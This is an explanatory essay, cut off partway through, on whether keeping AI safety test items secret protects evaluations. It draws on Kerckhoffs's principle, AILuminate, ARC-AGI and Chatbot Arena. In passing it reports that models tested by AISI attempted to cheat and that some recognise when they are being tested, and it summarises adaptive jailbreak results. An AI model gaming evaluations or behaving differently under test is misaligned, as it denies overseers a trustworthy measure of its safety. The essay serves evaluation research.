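# Secret safety tests and security through obscurity

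## What is Kerckhoffs's principle, and how does it apply to a test?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to requests that could lead to harm, or whether the model has abilities that someone could misuse to do serious damage. Government institutes, companies and non-profit bodies run such tests, and many keep the questions private. Models learn from enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes the questions and the right responses, a model can score well by repeating them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper in advance, and whose perfect score therefore means very little.

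Security engineers tend to distrust security through obscurity, which means relying on hiding how a system works as its main protection. Their complaint is that someone steals or guesses the hidden design, which leaves the system with no defence, perhaps without its owner knowing. The usual remedy is Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from nineteenth-century military ciphers. It says that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows all of it except one small secret, the key, which the owner can replace. A private safety test could fit either description, depending on what the evaluator is hiding and whether the hidden part can serve as a key.

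### Ciphers, keys and open designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie militaire*, an article that set out six requirements for military ciphers. Gantmann and Akhawe give them in English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not demand secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The third is that the correspondents must be able to carry the key in their heads and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe think that people often forget the clause about replacing the key, and the principle makes little sense without it. An army that loses a cipher machine to the enemy can keep using the same model if it changes the key that evening. If its security depended on keeping the design secret, it would have to invent a new machine and get it to every unit.

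The difference between key and mechanism is easy to see in a simple substitution cipher, the kind in puzzle books. The mechanism is the rule that each letter of the alphabet stands for another. The key is the particular table of replacements, and there are 26! possible tables (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), or about 400 million billion billion.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. The paper treats a secrecy system as a family of transformations, T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with its own probability of being used. Choosing a key selects one transformation, Tᵢ, which the sender uses to turn the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows every transformation and its probability, but not the value of i. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, lists the short version,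 "the enemy knows the system", as another formulation of the same rule.

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system being used. He anticipated the objection that real enemies often do not, and gave two replies. First, the enemy's uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. A codebreaker who does not know whether a message uses substitution or transposition can assign each a probability, then treat the choice of method as the first part of the key and the ordinary key as the rest. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because anyone who uses a system must expect others to discover it eventually.

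In Shannon's account, all the secrecy comes from the alternatives that the enemy cannot rule out, so a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. A random table of letters has an astronomical number of equally likely alternatives, but a designer's choice of method usually has only a handful, some much likelier than others, because designers read the same books and reuse what has worked before. A hidden design is therefore a kind of key, but a poor one, because an opponent can guess it and it is hard to change. A good key is small enough to guard, drawn at random, known to few people and very easy to replace. Petitcolas extends the point to security in general, arguing that any secret is a place where the system may break, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

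Computer security adopted the idea as "open design", one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko's university course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the passage.

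A footnote to the passage records some dissent, especially among people used to military security. The dissenters accepted that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance, but would still have kept its design secret, because an attacker who has to probe an unknown design needs more resources and runs a greater risk of detection. This treats obscurity as one layer among several, which is much easier to defend than using it as the main protection, although fewer people look for flaws in a hidden design. Obscurity is only an extra layer if the system would remain well protected after its design leaked; otherwise, it is the main protection.

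### The parts of a safety test

A hypothetical example in Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) helps define the terms. A model writes cooking instructions, and the evaluator wants to know whether they will injure anyone. The safety of the instructions is the construct, meaning the property the test is meant to measure. An item is one question, prompt or task in the test. In one of Gal's items, a cook with no utensil to lift french fries out of boiling oil asks whether to use their fingers. The grader is the rule, person or model that decides whether a response passes. Here it passes "no" and fails any response that would lead the cook to put their fingers in the oil. Gal's risk score is the proportion of items on which the model's answer would be dangerous to follow.

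The items on the list are a sample of the kitchen questions that the same authors, following the same instructions, might have written. That larger population is the test distribution. The questions that real cooks will ask the model form a different population, the deployment distribution, which may include things that never occurred to the authors.

If the developer has the list, the model may learn that fries call for a utensil without learning anything about a hot cake tin. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that performance improves on particular examples but does not carry over to new ones. When test items or their answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. This can happen by accident, because public tests spread across the web and developers collect training data from the web. MLCommons (2026), an industry non-profit that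 produces benchmarks, notes that even companies with policies against training on test data have trouble keeping it out of their growing datasets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

The standard remedy is a held-out test, a set of items that the developer never sees. In the public machine-learning competitions that Gal describes, organisers often keep two such sets in addition to the public one. They use one to rank entrants during the competition and the other to decide the final result, because an entrant can overfit even to unseen items by learning only whether each attempt did better than the last.

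AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, applies this arrangement on a large scale. It covers 12 categories of hazard, and for each language it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, and MLCommons split them into the two sets. A group of specialised AI models identifies which responses violate the published guidelines. Developers can practise offline with an open-source grader, but according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the official test uses a private one. The official prompts and the exact grader are therefore secret, while the hazard categories and the standard for judging responses are public.

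### Who attacks, and what the evaluator defends

With these terms the comparison between a cipher and a private test looks like this:

| A cipher | A private safety test |
|---|---|
| The correspondents | The evaluator |
| The enemy codebreaker | The developer that wants a good score, and possibly the model |
| The mechanism, which the enemy may know | The construct, the test distribution and the method of grading |
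| The key | The particular items in the official test |
| The message | The inference from the score to the model's behaviour in use |

The last row needs some explanation. Some items, in cybersecurity for instance, contain dangerous information, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give that as a separate reason for privacy. But most items are worth little in themselves. An evaluator hides the question about french fries so that a model's answer to it remains evidence of how the model would answer questions it was not asked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) divides this inference into two steps. First, if a model gets 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set right, one can expect a similar result on other questions from the same set. The second step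 is from the test distribution to the deployment distribution. Real tasks do not come from the test set, so this step assumes that the test tasks are a good proxy for them. Contamination invalidates the first step, and therefore the second, which depends on it.

Applied to a test, Kerckhoffs's principle would require the score to keep its meaning even if the developer knows the construct, the test distribution and the grader, and the only secret is which items were drawn. MLCommons comes close to this when it argues that the methodology should be open even though the prompts must stay private. Its earlier paper, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), proposed hiding the exact dataset while defining the hazards clearly, and conceded that hidden evaluation may reduce trust in the test. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), by contrast, keeps details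 of its methodology confidential as well, "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". In Shannon's terms, the institute has made the design part of the key, which raises the question of how many plausible designs a well-informed developer would have to consider.

Bucknall and colleagues defend this wider secrecy with the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into positive and negative. If the developer knows that the evaluator will look only at the true positive rate, the share of real positives that the program catches, the developer can raise that rate at the expense of other measures, in the extreme by having the program flag everything. A follower of Kerckhoffs would reply that a metric is defective if it fails once people know it, and that the evaluator should fix it. Gal's own experience partly supports this. In a competition to detect brain tumours in scans, a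 rule that penalised only false alarms would have rewarded a program that always answered "no tumour". The organisers went through many rounds of closing such loopholes before the competition began, the entrants had an incentive to find new ones, and the organisers improved the metric again for the following year. Open design invites this kind of outside scrutiny, but here it took a year, and a safety test that informs the release of a model may not have that long.

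The experience led Gal to the principle "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial", which serves the same purpose for tests as Shannon's pessimism does for ciphers. Gal's leading example is Volkswagen, whose cars detected laboratory conditions and cut their emissions during the test, then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit on the road. The principle applies even if few developers are that cynical, as long as someone gains from a good score and has some freedom in how to get it. It also covers innocent cases, since a test that withstands a developer who hunts for the test items should also withstand one who collects them by accident.

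The model being tested can also undermine a test. In July 2026 the British institute AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. A model can appear to have an ability because it completed a hard task, when it actually exploited the task or its environment. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Hiding test items from the developer solves neither problem, because the model has to see an item to answer it.

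### Where the comparison strains

A cipher does not transmit its key. Intercepted messages do give clues to the key, and Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English text are enough in principle to leave a single solution to a simple substitution cipher. But the enemy has to work to find that solution, and better ciphers make the work enormous. A secret test is easier to expose. When only the developer can run a model, the evaluator normally sends the test items through the developer's own interface, where, as Trask and colleagues point out, they arrive in plain text. The evaluator can ask for a promise that nobody will log them, but may have no way of checking. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, and never on the fully private one. Trask and colleagues propose hardware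 that keeps the items from the developer and the model from the evaluator, but this would not restore the secrecy of items already sent through the ordinary interface.

The adversary also builds the product being tested. Volkswagen's cars were in other people's hands, so the company had to write software that could detect a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer usually knows when tests take place and keeps control of the system throughout, so it could supply a different version for the test. Sometimes the evaluator has to tell the provider about a test in advance. Thousands of prompts asking for harmful material would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels the provider has already agreed to. The evaluator also needs the developer's consent, whereas someone sending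 coded messages doesn't need the codebreaker's. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as resting on companies' voluntary cooperation with outside testers.

A random cipher key gives no clue to the next one, so an enemy who has read the manual and seen a hundred old keys is no nearer to finding today's. Test items, however, are deliberately similar, so that results on some of them indicate how a model would do on the rest. The 12,000 practice prompts in AILuminate are therefore informative about the 12,000 official ones, and a developer can learn a good deal about the "key" from material that MLCommons publishes. Test items are also harder to replace, because people have to write and check them, whereas a computer can generate a new cipher key instantly. MLCommons holds reserve prompts so that it can rotate the official set.

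MLCommons publishes the practice prompts because it wants developers to use them to improve their models, while the hidden prompts help prevent overfitting. Cryptography has no equivalent, because a sender gains nothing when the enemy gets closer to finding the key. An evaluator, however, may be glad to see a developer study the hazard categories and train a model to handle them better. In Gal's kitchen, a developer might teach the model a stock reply about french fries, or might teach it to think about heat whenever someone reaches for something hot. Both approaches train for the test, and both models pass the item about the fries, but only the second model will keep a cook from taking a cake out of the oven with bare hands. Much actual training probably falls somewhere between the two.

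## What does hiding the questions protect, and what does it leave open?

Gal's evaluator could misjudge a model with a stock reply about french fries in two ways. First, if the model's developer had seen the list of questions, the model might do worse on new questions from the same writers. Hiding the list prevents this error. Second, even if the model did just as well on those new questions, real cooks might ask about things the writers never thought of. Hiding the list doesn't help with this.

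### Two parts of the error

Let S be the share of test items that a model fails, T its expected failure rate on fresh items from the test distribution, and D its expected failure rate in deployment. An evaluator who uses S as an estimate of D makes an error of S − D, which splits into two parts:

S − D = (S − T) + (T − D)

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes two steps of inference, one from the items used to the rest of the set and one from the set to real tasks. The parts correspond to these two steps. Because these are failure rates, a negative error makes the model look safer than it is.

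Suppose a developer gets hold of the kitchen questions and trains the model on the right answers, which teaches it nothing else. The model then fails none of the questions on the list, 30% of new questions by the same authors and 40% of the questions that real cooks ask. The measured failure rate is 40 percentage points too low, 30 because the list leaked and 10 because the authors' questions differ from the cooks'. With a secret list, the evaluator would have measured about 30%, which is still 10 points too low.

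Secrecy works on the first part because the developer finishes the model without knowing which items the evaluator holds. The model's behaviour is therefore independent of the draw, and on average those items are no easier for it than others from the same population. S can still differ from T by chance, typically by about √(T(1 − T)/n) for n independent items, which is about 0.27 percentage points for a failure rate of 10% and 12,000 items. The formula is useless once the developer has the items, since a model that has memorised every answer gets S = 0 whatever T is.

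*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3), draws a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. T is the failure rate corresponding to generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy lies between S and T, because two kinds of luck separate those numbers. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, and the evaluator may have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of questions. Only the first kind of luck matters to someone who wants to know about the fixed set.

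How sure an evaluator can be depends on whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy (on the specific questions in the test) or generalised accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions). The usual margin of error, based on the spread of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the report notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. It also compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but varied more from question to question, so an evaluator would gain more from adding new questions. On problems that asked whether arguments were logically valid, the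 models varied more from run to run on the same question, so repeated runs would help more.

A private safety test should normally aim to measure generalised accuracy, because nobody is interested in the hidden prompts for their own sake. But generalised accuracy covers only questions "similar to those included in the benchmark", meaning questions from the test distribution, so even a precise estimate of it gives no information about T − D.

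### How large the second part can be

The size of T − D depends partly on how different the two distributions are. One standard measure of this is total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under one distribution and its probability under the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose 50% of the kitchen test concerns frying, 30% baking and 20% knives, while real cooks ask about frying 30% of the time, baking 40% and knives 30%. Frying is the only topic more common in the test, by 20 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.2. A model that answers every frying question well and fails every question about baking or knives would fail 50% of the test and 70% of real questions, a gap of 20 percentage points. No model could have a larger gap, because this one fails every question on the topics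 that are more common in real use and none on frying.

The general argument is the same. Write f(x) for the probability that the model fails on question x, p(x) for the probability of that question in the test distribution and q(x) for its probability in deployment. Then

D − T = Σ f(x)[q(x) − p(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible questions. Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the model always fails where q is greater than p and never fails elsewhere. Its value is then exactly the total variation distance. The argument also works with the signs reversed, so the gap between T and D, in either direction, can never exceed that distance.

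The evaluator's choices determine p and the users' choices determine q, so hiding the test items drawn from p changes neither.

The bound is much easier to prove than to use. If one compares requests word for word, very few real ones will match anything the test writers would have written, so the distance is probably close to 1 and the bound permits almost any gap. Sorting requests by topic, as in the kitchen example, gives a more useful number, but only if we assume that the model fails equally often on test questions and real ones within each topic. Either way, the evaluator needs a sample of real requests to calculate the distance. In practice, the bound mainly shows what an evaluator would need to know to trust the second step.

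### AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, is a good example because its designers followed the textbook method closely. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, and MLCommons drew the practice set and the hidden official set at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazard categories. The prompts represent two kinds of user with malicious or vulnerable intent. "Naive" users ask outright for what they want, while "knowledgeable" users try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher.

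On its website, MLCommons calls all 12,000 practice prompts public. But according to Ghosh and colleagues, only a 10% sample (1,200 prompts) is open to everyone, and developers can get the rest on request.

The published hazard taxonomy has five physical hazards (such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons), five non-physical hazards (such as defamation and privacy), and two that depend on context (sexual content and specialised advice). The definitions are fairly specific. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but fails if it enables, encourages or endorses one. Medical or legal advice passes if the response includes a suitable disclaimer anywhere, and under the guidelines, human raters should not judge whether the advice is accurate.

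A system's score is the percentage of its responses that break these rules. For the top grade, "Excellent", MLCommons sets an absolute limit of 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system with a reference built from the two best-scoring smaller models with relatively open weights. A system earns "Good", for instance, if it breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference.

A violation rate of 0.1% in 12,000 prompts is 12 violations. The table lists a few possible results and the failure rates on new prompts of the same kind that would be compatible with each. These rates use standard 95% limits and assume the prompts are independent draws.

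| Violations | Prompts | Score | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12,000 | 0.1% | about 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 0 | 12,000 | 0% | up to about 0.025% |
| 1 | 1,000 (one hazard) | 0.1% | about 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 0 | 1,000 (one hazard) | 0% | up to about 0.3% |

If the true violation rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in 12,000 prompts is (1 − r)^12,000, which drops to 5% when r reaches about 0.025%. Finding no violations in the whole hidden set would therefore be strong evidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand prompts of this kind. The evidence for a single hazard is much weaker. MLCommons grades individual hazards by the same method, but even finding no violations in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate three times the limit for "Excellent".

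Treating the prompts as independent is generous, because MLCommons allowed suppliers to write some as variants of a new "seed" prompt, provided the variants were not essentially the same. In an extreme case, if prompts came in groups of four that always passed or failed together, the hidden set would be equivalent to only 3,000 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate of a model that passed every prompt would then be about 0.1% instead of 0.025%.

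Seeds could also weaken the secrecy of the hidden set, because a random split can put one variant of a seed in the practice set and another in the hidden one. A model that has memorised the first may find the second easier than a prompt from a new seed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues more broadly that training and test data from the same distribution overlap a great deal, and that generative AI needs tests in which no item is too similar to a training example. Nobody outside MLCommons can tell how far this applies to AILuminate without knowing how many hidden prompts share a seed with a practice prompt.

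The two-part split also leaves out mistakes by the automatic grader, because S, T and D are all defined as if its verdicts were correct. Ghosh and colleagues think these mistakes are the largest source of error in the scores. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless responses. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a hundred would give a perfectly safe model a score of about 1%, ten times the limit for the top grade, "Excellent". The other grades are less affected because they depend on a comparison with the reference system, which is graded in the same way, but "Excellent" has no such comparison.

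No system has come close enough for the calculation to matter in practice, at least in the published English results for version 1.0. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, all from 2024, of which four earned "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor".

### Checking whether the secret has held

MLCommons has two ways to find out whether the first part of the error is growing. One is to rotate in some of its reserve prompts. If a system does clearly better on the old hidden prompts than on newly added ones from the same pool, its developer has probably had some access to the old ones, deliberately or otherwise. Rotating prompts is like changing a key, except that it can also reveal that someone had copied the old one.

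The other check compares practice scores with hidden scores. MLCommons says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, its Q&A page for version 1.1, that it balanced the two sets so that a system should score similarly on both. It asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, because doing so would stop the practice score from predicting the official one. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that a developer had trained on them anyway. With failure rates around 10%, two independent sets of 12,000 prompts each would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.8 percentage points.

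MLCommons does not seem to have published such a comparison for version 1.0 or later releases. Developers whose official and practice grades differ significantly can ask MLCommons to investigate, but they can't see which official prompts their system failed. This protects the prompts, but outsiders still lack a simple piece of evidence that the hidden set works as intended. MLCommons could publish each system's official and practice totals without revealing any prompts.

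Better technology can also protect the first part. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations, in which they tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. As Isaac and colleagues describe it, the arrangement hid the prompts from Google and the model from the evaluators, much as Trask and colleagues propose. If it works as intended, S remains a fair estimate of T even for a developer nobody trusts. But the prompts are still the ones that MLCommons' suppliers thought of, so D is as uncertain as before.

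### Requests of another kind

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model fails on exactly 0.1% of prompts of AILuminate's kind, and that the hidden set measures this perfectly. Now consider the real requests that touch on the same hazards. Suppose 90% of them resemble the test prompts, while 10% are of another kind that the test never includes, and the model fails on 5% of those. Its failure rate in deployment is

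0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

or about six times its test score, although nobody leaked a single prompt. In a million such requests the model would fail about 5,900 times, while someone relying on the test would expect 1,000.

The whole error here is in the second part. If the other kind of request is absent from the test, the total variation distance is 0.1, which would allow a far worse result. A model that always failed on the other kind would have the same test score but a failure rate of just over 10% in deployment. Making the hidden set a hundred times larger would measure the 0.1% more precisely but wouldn't change the 0.59%. Even a model that never failed on the tested kind would have to fail on less than 1% of the other kind to stay within the limit in deployment.

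The numbers are hypothetical, but it's easy to think of requests that could make up the missing 10%. AILuminate sends a single prompt and grades a single response, so it can't detect whether a model would give a user dangerous help a little at a time over a long conversation. Its prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms. It also leaves out expert attackers, who would adapt their methods to a particular model. Ghosh and colleagues expect these attackers to get unsafe responses substantially more often.

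That last group makes the second part especially hard to define. PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, ran a preliminary study for MLCommons in which software repeatedly adjusted its prompts to get round a model's safeguards. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on another. An attacker who works like this chooses requests after seeing how the model behaves, so the deployment distribution depends on the model. A fixed set of prompts, however well hidden, can't represent that distribution for every system.

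MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft release, gives some idea of what happens when the kind of prompt changes but the hazards and grading logic stay the same. Of the 39 unnamed systems in its results, 35 got a lower grade under attack than on ordinary hazardous prompts. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from "Good" to "Poor". On the published scale, a "Good" system violates the rules in at most 23.1% of its responses and a "Poor" one in at least 46.3%, so the failure rate for those five at least doubled.

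These results show that a good grade on one population of prompts can be a poor guide to another population about the same hazards. They don't measure deployment, because the benchmark uses deliberately difficult attacks and nobody knows what share of real requests are jailbreaks. The gap also depends on the model, since four systems kept their grade. Two systems with the same ordinary score may therefore have quite different values of D.

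Measuring the gap directly would require real requests. An appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper lists ways a benchmark can fail, with remedies and whether MLCommons has adopted them. One failure is that the test prompts differ substantially from what people send to systems in use. The suggested remedy is to compare the test set with prompts from a working system and publish the differences. MLCommons had not adopted this remedy, nor had it taken prompts from deployed systems. The benchmark's designers did compare the length of their prompts with those in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and 15 volunteers each checked a few dozen prompts for realism, but neither check shows how often real users make each kind of request.

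They did not use real prompts because users' privacy and the nature of the requests would make that almost impossible. An AI company could do so more easily because it already receives its users' requests, but it also has an interest in the score. MLCommons acknowledged the consequence when it warned, with its French results, that the tests "only have negative predictive power". This means that a bad result reveals a weakness, while a good one shows only that the test found no critical weakness.

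MLCommons relies on rules where secrecy cannot help. It discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and may exclude developers who use them. Its example is a developer who analyses the topics in the hazard categories and tunes a system to refuse questions about them selectively. Breaches can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and developers' own declarations.

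It needs such a rule because neither a fresh draw nor a sealed computer would expose the tuning. Suppose a developer trains on the practice prompts, or on its own imitations of them, and the model learns what such prompts have in common instead of memorising particular ones. Its failure rate then falls on both the hidden prompts and the reserve prompts. S and T fall together and still agree, so every check on the first part finds nothing wrong. Whether D has also fallen depends on what the model learned.

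## Can a developer train for a test it has never seen?

Training to the test distribution means training on material similar to a test's items without seeing the items themselves. It can raise scores, sometimes by a lot, but people disagree about whether the model learns the behaviour the test is meant to measure or only how to handle that kind of test.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of abilities such as knowledge or reasoning, because many models have taken the same ones. There is less evidence from safety tests, but a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses the question almost directly.

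### Practising for multiple choice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of a test's tasks into training. Besides writing imitation questions, this includes adding question-and-answer material to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as some developers had done. Others had chosen their training data partly by which mixture gave the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues don't regard any of this as malpractice.

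One study tested 56 models on two benchmarks that were very influential at the time, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (maths problems that take several steps). It compared models trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention training models for benchmark tasks around then. With the same pretraining computing power, the newer models scored on average 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

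The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. This removed more than nine-tenths of the gap on each test, leaving the newer models with a lead of only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

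Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers could not check this directly. Instead, they tried to recreate the gap by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had beaten them by. This shows that practice could have produced the whole gap, though not that it did so for every model.

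Leaked questions could also have produced the newer models' lead, so the researchers changed the format of some tests but kept the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt includes four possible answers and the model picks one. In the "cloze" format, the prompt includes only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation. The table shows the newer models' lead in each format, in percentage points. ARC Challenge has school-level questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

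| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice exams without knowing much more, since memorised answers would not easily explain why their advantage depended so much on the layout. A secret version of MMLU would not have protected against this, because skill at multiple choice helps just as much on questions that nobody has seen.

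Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid such training. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common. The researchers suggest that evaluators should likewise give every model the same practice before comparing them. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it is less useful for testing the safety of a particular product, because retraining the model changes the product being tested.

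### New questions every day

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has no fixed list of questions that a developer could obtain in advance. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models were on the leaderboard.

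"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could learn much more than others about what visitors to Chatbot Arena ask. Developers who serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models, so developers with more models in more contests collect more prompts. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. Old prompts are a fair guide to new ones. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very close matches.

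To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena material in their training data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of a small Meta model.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
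| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak check of that because it tests knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering requests everywhere without knowing any more. A better check would use requests from people unlike the Arena's visitors, who are often software developers and fond of puzzles. The experiment also doesn't show whether Google or OpenAI trained on the prompts they received.

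A developer could raise its Arena score without any training. The organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine rivals in between.

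The gap between the identical copies was due to chance, and it was well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score. But a developer who keeps the highest of 27 scores is partly selecting for luck. The same would happen on a hidden test if the developer could enter many candidates and choose among them afterwards. The winning score would, on average, overstate that candidate's ability, even if nobody had seen the questions.

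### Puzzles that had not leaked

ARC-AGI is a reasoning test made up of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep some of the puzzles private, and OpenAI's o3 never took the fully private version of the test.

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, concluded from the 2025 results that AI models were overfitting to it even though some of its puzzles were private. It said the private puzzles were too similar to the public ones, and newer models could adapt what they had learned to puzzles somewhat different from those in their training data, so models could overfit without a leak. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had caused the overfitting on purpose.

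The evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. It presumably learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data. But the public puzzles had been online since 2019, and knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says the organisers believe the familiarity helps but can't quantify how much.

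The foundation's paper on the next version of the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could do this deliberately. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles of the same type and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones and repeats the process. This can produce millions of puzzles, so a private puzzle is likely to resemble at least one that the model has practised on.

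The winners of the 2025 competition did something similar openly. They trained a small model on synthetic puzzles, and it scored 24% on the private set for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The model also trained further during the test, so the score wasn't due to the synthetic puzzles alone. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams scored over 85% on the private set, with a top score of 91.25%.

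The usual checks for overfitting don't detect training for an unseen test. Developers often search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact copies, near copies and similar meanings. A search like that should find a copied puzzle, but a new puzzle with its own rule isn't a copy. And if the test is secret, the developer has no items to search for.

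Comparing public and private scores has the same limitation. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a puzzle-solving system scored 76.11% on the public puzzles used to develop it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and cites the small gap as evidence of limited overfitting. The gap is reasonable evidence about those particular public puzzles, but practice on synthetic puzzles would have raised both scores. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found larger drops of 10–20% between public and private sets, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both.

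### Earned gains and narrow gains

A student who works through practice papers and then passes an unseen exam has normally learned something, and nobody calls that cheating. Similarly, if a developer uses its own imitation prompts to teach a model not to help with violent crime, and the model then refuses the hidden prompts too, the developer arguably deserves credit.

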